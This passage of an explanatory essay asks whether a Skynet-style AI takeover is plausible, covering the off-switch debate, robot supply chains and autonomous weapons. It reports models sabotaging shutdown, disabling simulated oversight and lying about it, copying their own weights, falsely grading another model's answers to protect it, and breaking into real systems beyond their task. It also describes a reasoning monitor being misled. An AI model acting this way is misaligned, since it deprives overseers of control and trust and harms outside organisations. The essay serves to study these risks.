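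Zador and LeCun supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspected that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. The two did worry about weapons, and thought armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight World War III, but under human command.

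LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers debated it with him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a hypothetical robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot will press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though it has "no built-in survival instinct, nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

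For example, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person switches the robot off on the way. Leaving the person alone is then worth 0.99 on average, while pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses the button.

Zador questioned whether this was the best solution, because a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, perhaps from other robots that people have built for protection. If attacking the person carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the coffee, the attack is worth only 0.95, and the robot does better to leave the person alone. Russell replied that the problem he had defined contained no such risk, and that Zador was changing the calculation.

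Russell's mathematics is right, and Zador is right that the result holds only if resisting is easy for the robot. But this is less reassuring than Zador suggested, because a weak robot's good reason to behave weakens as the robot gets stronger. Zador replied that an omnipotent robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can ever switch off. Zador gave a decent argument against robots killing everyone, but hardly any against people losing control of them.

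LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself. That is true of a single delivery, but the chess robot always has another game to win, and a program meant to make as much money as possible always has more to make. He also thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent to leave no way of adding more later. He compared the safeguards to brakes, which cars have because they would kill people without them.

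LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as an example. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, as any sensible organisation does when it sees bad side effects. Russell answered that it had still put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system. They seem to disagree about whether people will always get a second try. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took part in the debate and later chaired the international safety report. He worried that more powerful systems would do more damage with each mistake and leave less time to react. People can also correct a system only if it lets them, which was the problem in the example of the chess robot and draughts.

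As a last resort, LeCun proposed a second machine built only to neutralise the first. He expected it to win if the two had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Russell found the suggestion terrifying, and Bengio took him to mean that the second machine would have weapons and could be misaligned too. LeCun preferred to compare it to a police force with authority only over AI.

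The argument about evolution is a good answer to the example of Radius, since it gives a reason to think that intelligence alone won't make a machine crave power. It doesn't apply to Russell's robot, whose only goal is to fetch coffee. LeCun also argued that goals adopted as a means are much weaker than goals built in by evolution or a designer, which is partly a question for experiments. He said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, but this no longer holds, because companies now sell AI agents that pursue a goal for hours.

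Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not when the stakes were existential. A later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* found that nobody had changed their mind much.

### The off-switch game

Russell had already helped work out why a robot might leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act immediately without giving the person a say, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

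The robot's goal is to do whatever is good for its owner, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it estimates that an action is worth +10 to its owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and its owner judges well, the owner will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot defers to its owner.

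Now suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, but the owner wrongly blocks one good action in ten. Waiting for the owner's decision is worth 9 on average and acting is worth 10, so the robot acts. Its only goal is still to benefit its owner, but it judges that the owner is more likely to be wrong than it is.

Between these cases, the robot tolerates some mistakes by its owner. The table is based on the same payoffs and an owner who is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

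| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Owner's error rate at which waiting stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any errors at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. A robot never loses by waiting for a person who judges perfectly, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives it free information. For a person who makes mistakes, and a robot whose estimates follow a bell curve, they derived a formula for the incentive to wait:

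Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits if Δ is positive. Uncertainty pushes it towards waiting, as long as the person's choices depend at least partly on what is actually good. If the switch went off at random, only the second term would be left and the robot would have no reason to protect the switch.

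A robot shouldn't always defer to people. The team's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't make a robot as uncertain as they like about what people want, because a robot that has no idea is useless. In the team's simulations, a stronger incentive to accept oversight eventually reduced the value the robot could produce, and did so more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

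The game leaves out some ways a robot could get around its switch, because the robot moves only once and can learn only from its owner's decision. The team acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The game's bigger assumption is that the robot aims to do what is good for its owner, which engineers do not know how to guarantee. The coin-collecting agent, for example, had the wrong goal and no uncertainty about what its trainers wanted.

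### Do real models resist being switched off?

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would allow a shutdown. The models worked through maths problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

A Google DeepMind team built a similar test to find out why. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a user asks the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro to collect a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. When the model asks for its third problem, it learns that the next request will shut it down, before it has submitted any answers. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted how often the model simply made the request.

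| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less alarming than it looks because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including trying to submit answers early or save work as well as tampering with the shutdown. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind's team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did, since the model had two orders and no clear indication of which took priority.

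Palisade had tried its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind team confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than theirs. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and 1,000 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

One reader of the DeepMind post thought the team had missed the point. The worry had always been that models would infer that shutdown interferes with their task, the reader wrote, and this requires no survival instinct. In the reader's view, the models had now made that inference but for now gave priority to explicit instructions, and a fix for this one case wouldn't cover other unwanted behavior that might help with a task. A member of the team replied that resisting shutdown to finish a particular job is different from a general tendency to stay on,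 and that the experiment gave no additional evidence of the general tendency. The reader thought resistance for the sake of a particular job was exactly what the theory predicts.

They agree on most of what happened. The models resisted shutdown because they had unfinished work, much as Omohundro expected, and stopped resisting once they finished it, much as LeCun expected. The results are evidence against a strong drive to survive for its own sake, since even the threat of deletion made no difference. They are weaker evidence of what a model would do on a long-running task when its instructions don't cover the situation, which is how many people use agents.

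The models may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning included this possibility in a third of the cases where it had no advance warning and did not comply. There were fewer cases where it did not comply despite an explicit instruction to do so, but its reasoning included the possibility in 89 per cent of them.

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a later paper from Palisade Research, moved the test to a real robot dog. A language model with access to the dog's camera controlled it as it patrolled a room containing a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten physical trials, the true rate on the dog could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. An explicit instruction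 to allow the shutdown reduced resistance in simulation but did not end it.

The robot dog is the closest example here to a scene from the film, but it is still very different from one. The model kept patrolling, or tried to, but did nothing to the person who pressed the button.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a simulation in which an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the AI system could cancel the automatic call for help. In a commentary, LawAI wrote that the results suggested models had "virtually no hard red lines" when their survival or goals were at stake. It also called the scenario extreme. As with the maths problems, it is hard to tell how closely a model's behaviour in a staged emergency matches what it would do in a real one.

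The results of a 2026 study are harder to explain by self-preservation. Researchers gave models tasks whose results could get another AI model shut down. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro marked the other model's wrong answers as correct and invented elaborate technical reasons to justify the marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do tasks that would get the other model shut down. A model gains nothing obvious for its own task by protecting another one, so the explanation is different from Omohundro's. Either the model had picked up a goal that nobody gave it on purpose, or it was copying the way people in its training data behave towards colleagues.

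### What the 2026 safety report concluded

The *International AI Safety Report* uses evidence published before December 2025, so it covers the early shutdown tests but not the events of the following summer. It concluded that AI systems at the time did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. According to the report, loss of control would require three things: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The report did not include the ability to physically repair or reproduce itself, which Singer had required of a robot army.

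In tests, AI models have shown only partial ability to escape human control. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves, and AI agents lost track of long tasks. A real loss of control would require a model to use several of these abilities in sequence, over a long time, outside a laboratory.

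Researchers were less sure whether AI systems would tend to turn on people. Models had become better at recognising tests, so a model might behave well in a test but differently in use. There was also some early evidence that more capable systems exploit flawed feedback more often. A system's opportunity to do harm depends on people, who decide whether to connect it to a power grid or a bank and what it may do there without permission. Competition may push them to give it more access than is wise.

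The report describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

One part of this judgement was soon outdated. The paper described sustained autonomous operation as out of reach, although it noted that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Within months, Anthropic was examining test runs in which its models had worked for 10 to 34 hours.

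### The models that broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment, the incident that prompted newspapers to mention Skynet. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cybersecurity tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems on three occasions. In August the company found a fourth case, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

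Each test was a type of exercise that security professionals also use, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside partner had set up the environment incorrectly. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

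Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It published malicious software in a public repository that programmers use worldwide. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and through one of them the model reached a real security company's database. The repository removed the software within an hour. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that examine newly published software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model also broke into outside systems, but stopped after identifying them as real. The January case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

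In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, reporting in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

To reach this diagnosis, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet after only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers then replayed one decisive moment with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possibility in 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent,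 but took the harmful path about as often as before. It stopped publishing the software by its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the target was real.

The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task, but in 40 per cent when that message came three steps earlier. LeCun's remedy of adding a safeguard when a problem appears worked here, but its effect weakened after a few steps of the model's own activity.

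In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, always after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Others put more of the blame on people. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the OpenAI breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and he saw the same problem at Anthropic in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. An analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* doubted that the models were escaping on their own, since neither company's incidents would have happened without prompting. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four cases, but it also wants its models to behave well when isolation fails,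 and these did not. In a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

A badly specified goal is the motive that best fits Anthropic's four cases. The models' instructions were to find a secret, with no mention of which systems were off limits. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to evade oversight. The cases are closer to Russell's coffee robot, which does harm while carrying out an ordinary errand, and show nothing like Skynet's fear or even the chess robot's concern about being unplugged. Anthropic was investigating its own products, but it also agreed to an independent inquiry by METR, an organisation that evaluates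 AI models, with access to its records and staff.

Nobody tried to switch off any of the models, so none of them had to resist. In the off-switch game, the owner learns what the robot intends to do before it acts, whereas Anthropic learned about the January break-in seven months after it happened. Anthropic has since added monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, and its tests suggest that this would work. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same wrong conclusion the model had reached, that none of it was real.

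## Could robots fight and sustain themselves without people?

The AI models that broke into real systems in 2026 affected only software. To hunt survivors as Skynet does, an AI would also need machines that can cross rubble, open doors, handle weapons and keep running with nobody left to charge and repair them. In 2009 Singer called robots that could fuel, repair and reproduce themselves "far beyond the scope of anything that now exists". Robots have improved a great deal since then, but more at moving around than at maintaining themselves.

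### Good legs, clumsy hands

Robots now walk well. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Takahiro Miki and colleagues described a four-legged robot that completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time a human hiker should take. Walking on two legs is harder because the robot is always close to falling over. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?* (2026) explains that software rebalances a humanoid (a robot with a roughly human shape) hundreds of times a second. Humanoids now mostly learn to walk in simulation.

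Humanoid robots ran and boxed at China's robot games in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). But a boxing match is a poor guide to combat, because the opponent stays in the ring and someone can pick up a robot that falls.

Hands are a bigger problem. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) reports that humanoid hands still fail regularly when adjusting to an unfamiliar object, and that the robots cannot reliably open different kinds of packaging.

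Some of the best factory figures come from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars. According to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), its humanoid robot fits self-tapping nuts on a car production line with a 98 per cent success rate, up from 90.2 per cent four months earlier. The robot also sorts flexible parts with 90 per cent success. Parolari (2026) notes in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the 98 per cent applies to one task and that people still have to step in.

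The robot works in 76-second cycles. If it makes one attempt per cycle, it makes about 380 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fails seven or eight times, compared with about 37 at the earlier success rate. That is fast progress, but a person still has to deal with the misplaced nuts.

Wheeled and flying robots have been useful for longer because they avoid some of these difficulties. A robot on wheels doesn't need to balance, and a drone that only watches doesn't need hands. Suppliers sold 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, according to an industry press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That was nearly half of the professional service robots in the survey and about 17 times the number of full-size humanoids. But a delivery robot cannot climb a ladder, and a small battery-powered drone usually has to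 land within the hour.

### How much do they do on their own?

In November 2026 Xiaomi announced that its latest robot had taken on an eight-hour shift in a car factory for the first time, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) reported that two robots covered the shift, and that there were doubts about how much real autonomy the company's video shows. Viewers can't tell from such a video whether someone off camera is helping.

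The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, is more cautious than the makers. In a press release on LiveNews.co.nz, it describes most current uses of humanoids as specialised and says they often need teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. This seems to conflict with the federation's own definition of a humanoid, which requires the robot to operate autonomously.

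Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions had bought them, or companies were using them to generate AI training data. Carmakers were still only testing humanoids, usually fewer than ten and sometimes a few dozen. BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina, was still field-testing its humanoids in August 2026. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reported expert warnings that such robots may not make factories as efficient as their supporters claim.

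By contrast, a Chinese industry report from the same month, summarised by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, claims that humanoids have moved past small trials into routine use at scale. But 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, describes manufacturers using them on "trial factory lines". The federation's account seems more believable, partly because a trade body for robot makers has little reason to play down the industry's newest product. Investors may also have doubts. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that the American robot maker Boston Dynamics shelved a stock market listing and that Chinese regulators slowed a rush of listings by humanoid companies.

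### How many could be active at once?

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids exist, and shipment counts for the first half of 2026 vary. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research company IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, up 432 per cent in a year. The industry report that Tao and Zhang covered puts China's shipments at more than 40,000.

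Some of the disagreement probably comes from what people count. The International Federation of Robotics put humanoid sales for 2025 at about 7,000, but it counted only full-size robots taller than 140 centimetres and left out consumer and military models. The G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 130 centimetres tall, too short to be included.

In this hypothetical example, a single AI controls the whole fleet, taken to be IDC's 25,000 robots. Ubergizmo's *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7* (2026) describes a humanoid that Samsung plans to unveil early in 2027. It runs for two to four hours on up to 1.6 kilowatt-hours of battery. The example uses an assumed runtime of three hours and an assumed charger output of 800 watts, which would refill the battery in two hours.

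A robot that waits at its charger until its battery is full works three hours in every five. At any moment, 15,000 of the 25,000 robots would be active, about as many as there are soldiers in an army division. Samsung's robot avoids the wait by swapping its own empty packs for full ones at a dock. If the whole fleet could do this, nearly all 25,000 could be active at once, as long as about 16,700 spare sets of batteries were charging. Electricity would not be a problem, because the whole fleet would draw about 13 megawatts, roughly the output of one large offshore wind turbine in a strong wind.

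Replacing losses is harder. If the force loses 1 per cent of its robots every day, it will shrink or grow until daily losses equal daily production, so the largest force it can sustain is 100 times the number of robots made per day.

| Annual production | Basis | Robots per day | Time to replace 1,000 | Largest force sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Full-size humanoids sold in 2025 | 19 | 52 days | 1,900 |
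| 50,000 | IDC's half-year count, doubled | 137 | 7 days | 13,700 |
| 90,000 | Bank of America's forecast for 2026 | 247 | 4 days | 24,700 |
| 1.2 million | Bank of America's forecast for 2030 | 3,300 | 7 hours | 329,000 |

At IDC's rate, the force of 25,000 would lose 250 robots on the first day and gain 137. Reuters reports forecasts for both 2026 and 2030, and the number forecast for 2030 would make a much bigger army possible. Forecasts this far ahead can be badly wrong, but recent ones have been too low. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the bank Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000.

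Cost would not rule out a large force either. Blake estimates that an industrial humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000 to make, so a million would cost $30 billion to $150 billion, which several governments could afford.

All these figures assume that the factories keep running during the war, and at present people run them.

### Where a battery comes from

Samsung's robot has two battery packs, each with about 40 cylindrical cells slightly larger than AA batteries. Each cell holds 5 amp-hours at about 3.6 volts, so a pack stores roughly 720 watt-hours. To make more cells, a robot force would have to take over every step below or persuade people to keep doing the work.

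| Step | What machines already do | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mining lithium, nickel and other minerals | Driverless lorries carry ore at some large mines | Blasting rock, changing tyres, repairing diggers |
| Refining | Control systems regulate heat and flow | Clearing blockages, replacing pumps, testing samples |
| Making cells | Machines coat, wind, fill and test them | Fixing jams, changing worn tools, setting up new production runs |
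| Transport | Automated cranes unload ships at some ports | Crewing ships, driving most lorries, repairing roads |
| Charging | Software balances the electricity grid | Mending power lines, maintaining power stations |
| Fitting the pack | Samsung's robot is meant to do this itself | Replacing the robot's motors, joints and wiring |

Ubergizmo writes that the self-swapping design removes people "from the maintenance loop entirely". That is true only of the first half of the last row, because a robot that can change its own battery still can't replace a broken knee.

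Across the rest of the table, machines do much of the routine work, while people deal with whatever breaks. Repairs call for the kind of handling that robots do worst, because breakdowns vary, happen in awkward places and require someone to work out what went wrong. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps and a robot gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, as Xiaomi's robot does with nuts. If one mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish only about 36 per cent of its repairs.

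A robot force could live off existing supplies for a while. The 25,000 robots and their spares would need about as much battery capacity as 900 electric cars. If each set lasted 1,000 charges and the robots worked around the clock, the first batteries would wear out after about seven months. After that, the robots could take cells from abandoned cars if their hands were good enough to dismantle the packs and build new ones.

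Chips would be much harder to replace. The factories that make the most advanced ones depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Specialist engineers have to install and service those machines. Existing chips might keep working for years, and robots could salvage some from phones and computers, but a growing army would eventually need new ones.

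The world's five million industrial robots would probably make a poor workforce for building an army, because most are arms bolted to a factory floor, repeating a job that an engineer has set up. They also need replacing. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, but the number in use rose by only about 410,000, or 9 per cent. That implies that roughly 190,000 went out of service that year, even with people maintaining them.

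Skynet starts a nuclear war before it builds an army. This is about the worst way it could begin, because the war would wreck power stations, ports and chip factories and kill the people who run them. An AI would do better to keep people working for as long as possible. Miners don't know who will use the lithium they dig up, so an AI that could pay for it might not need to threaten anyone. Dependence on human workers is therefore good protection against machines openly at war with people, but much weaker protection before the war starts.

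### Does a killer robot need legs?

According to destinyland, an engineering professor in the 2009 poll called two-legged robots "largely impractical". That still seems right for fighting. Legs use power even when the robot stands still, and a walking robot tends to fall over if it loses power or takes a hit, while a wheeled one stops. A standing human figure is also an easy target. The International Federation of Robotics does not require a humanoid to have legs, and many factory floors are flat enough for wheels.

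The argument for giving robots a human shape is that people built stairs, door handles, ladders, lorry cabs and spanners to suit their own bodies, so a robot with the same reach and similar hands could in principle use them all without anyone having to modify them. Samsung is developing a five-fingered hand for its robot for much the same reason, because it wants the robot to assemble electronics.

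This argument applies better to mechanics than to soldiers. A drone or a tracked vehicle can attack people without opening a toolbox. But a robot that had to repair a pump in a refinery would find the ladder, the valve and the spare parts all laid out for a human, so a force that wanted to survive without people would need human-like machines mainly behind the lines. (The Terminators have another reason to look human, which is to get past guards. A robot doesn't need that to kill someone from the air.)

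### Robots under someone else's control

A person could also take over a fleet of robots and use it to attack people. In the 2009 Slashdot discussion that destinyland started, one reader thought that if a robot could destroy a city block, some people would gladly hack into it and make it do so.

Security researchers have since shown that commercial robots can be easy to hack. In *Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (2017), Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of the security company IOActive reported nearly 50 security flaws in home, business and industrial robots from several makers. Some robots accepted commands without properly checking who had sent them. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including humanoids. It let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

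This kind of flaw matters more when a few companies dominate the market. Unitree and Agibot, another Chinese company, account for about three-quarters of humanoid shipments, according to ChinaTechNews. A single mistake in one company's software could therefore expose a large share of the world's humanoids to attack at once. The attacker would still have to keep the robots running, and owners could lock the doors and switch off the chargers. Most of the robots would then stop the same day, because their batteries last two to four hours.

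A hijacked robot isn't rebelling, because it still obeys whoever controls it. Better passwords, software updates and arrests all help against a hijacker, but they don't fix a robot whose own goal is wrong. Giving a robot a good goal doesn't make it any safer if anyone nearby can replace its instructions.

The two cases overlap if the hijacker is an AI agent. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and a humanoid robot with an internet connection is also a computer that an agent could break into. The agent would then be turning on people, using robots it had hijacked. That is close to the film, in which Skynet makes the decisions and the Terminators carry them out.

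### What would change the assessment?

A robot army that could outlast humanity was not possible in late 2026. The amount of human work each robot depended on was a much bigger obstacle than the number of robots, so production figures alone are a poor warning sign.

Engineers have long thought about how to remove that work. In 1980, the NASA study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* considered a lunar factory that would build copies of itself from Moon rock. The study used the term "closure" for how much of its own needs such a system can supply. It suggested that the factory might make most of its own parts but import some that are light and hard to produce, such as microelectronics and ball bearings. Such a factory could grow quickly, but only while the imports kept arriving. Robots already help build other robots at companies such as Fanuc in Japan, but Fanuc still depends on people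 and outside suppliers.

Repair reliability is a better measure to watch. If a robot got each step right 99.9 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent, it would complete about 95 per cent of its 50-step repairs. Xiaomi cut its failure rate on nuts from 9.8 to 2 per cent in four months, and two more improvements of that size would take it below 0.1 per cent. That was one task in a setting people had arranged for it, and Modern Robotics & A.I. still describes reliable work on unfamiliar jobs as an unsolved problem. But it would be rash to assume robots will stay bad at repairs for decades.

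More worrying signs would be humanoids that routinely diagnose and repair one another, or a factory that runs for a year and recovers from breakdowns without anyone going inside. The same would have to happen at mines, power stations and chip plants before robots could do without people. Samsung intends to staff all its factories with humanoids by 2030, according to Ubergizmo. If it succeeds, the number of human technicians it still employs will be a better measure of the robots' independence than the number of robots.

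## Can military robots already decide to kill?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without any further human decision, even though people build, fuel and launch it. Navies have had such weapons since at least 1980, when the American Phalanx gun entered service on warships. But Phalanx is designed to shoot at missiles, and it is surprisingly hard to establish whether an autonomous weapon has ever picked out a person and killed them.

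The software in these weapons compares what the sensors detect with a stored pattern or rule, and the weapon fires if the match is close enough. The word "decide" suggests more than this. A landmine applies a very crude rule of the same kind, since it explodes when anything heavy enough presses on it. Newer weapons have better rules and, unlike a mine, can search for targets.

### In, on and out of the loop

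*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, sorted robotic weapons by how much a person is involved. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person orders it to. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets itself, but a person watches and can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop selects and attacks targets without any human input.

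Two weapons with the same label can differ a great deal in how much thought a person gives to each attack. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, proposed a finer scale in *Staying in the loop* (2016). At one end, a person studies a target before starting the attack. At the next level, the person chooses from a list of targets drawn up by a program. At the level after that, the program chooses the target and the person only approves or rejects it. Human Rights Watch's definition would count all three as having a human in the loop.

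In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, humans approved every strike but contributed very little to the decision.

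A human on the loop can also have little real control. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last six kilometres in 20 seconds. In that time a sailor would have to notice that the ship's gun had chosen the wrong target, be sure of it, and stop the gun. Navies give Phalanx an automatic mode because people react too slowly to do the gun's job, and this also makes them poor at supervising it.

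### One attack, step by step

Many Ukrainian attack drones now carry terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight. An operator flies the drone by video, spots an armoured vehicle and marks it on the screen. A few hundred metres from the target, Russian jamming blocks the radio signal and the operator's screen goes blank. The software keeps tracking the marked shape from one camera image to the next and steers the drone into it.

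In this attack, a person chose the vehicle and the drone carried out the final part alone. The table compares that drone with Phalanx in its automatic mode and with the original Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it.

| Step | Drone with terminal guidance | Phalanx, automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where and when | Operator | Crew, by switching it on | Crew, by programming a search area |
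| Finding an object | Operator, on video | Search radar | Radio receiver |
| Judging what it is | Operator, sometimes with software that highlights vehicles | Software, from speed and course | Software, from the radar's signal |
| Approving the attack | Operator | Nobody, unless the crew steps in | Nobody |
| Aiming or steering | Software, at the end | Software | Software |
| Calling it off | Operator, until the link fails | Crew, if there is time | Nobody |

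The drone has a human in the loop, Phalanx has one on the loop and Harpy has none after launch. Turning the drone into something like Harpy would not take a big technical step. If the software already highlights vehicles for the operator, an engineer could send its selection straight to the guidance system. The result would work, though perhaps badly. This is one reason evidence about autonomous attacks is so poor. Investigators can find a camera and a computer chip in the wreckage, but those parts don't show whether a person approved the attack.

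### What has happened in combat

There is good evidence that weapons defending ships and vehicles against incoming fire shoot without waiting for a person to approve each shot. CNN reported that in January 2024 the American destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a cruise missile that Yemen's Houthi movement had fired, after the missile came within about a mile. For more than a decade, Israeli tanks have carried Trophy, a system that automatically intercepts rockets and anti-tank missiles. These systems aim at objects, and they are used in places where anything moving that fast is almost certainly a weapon.

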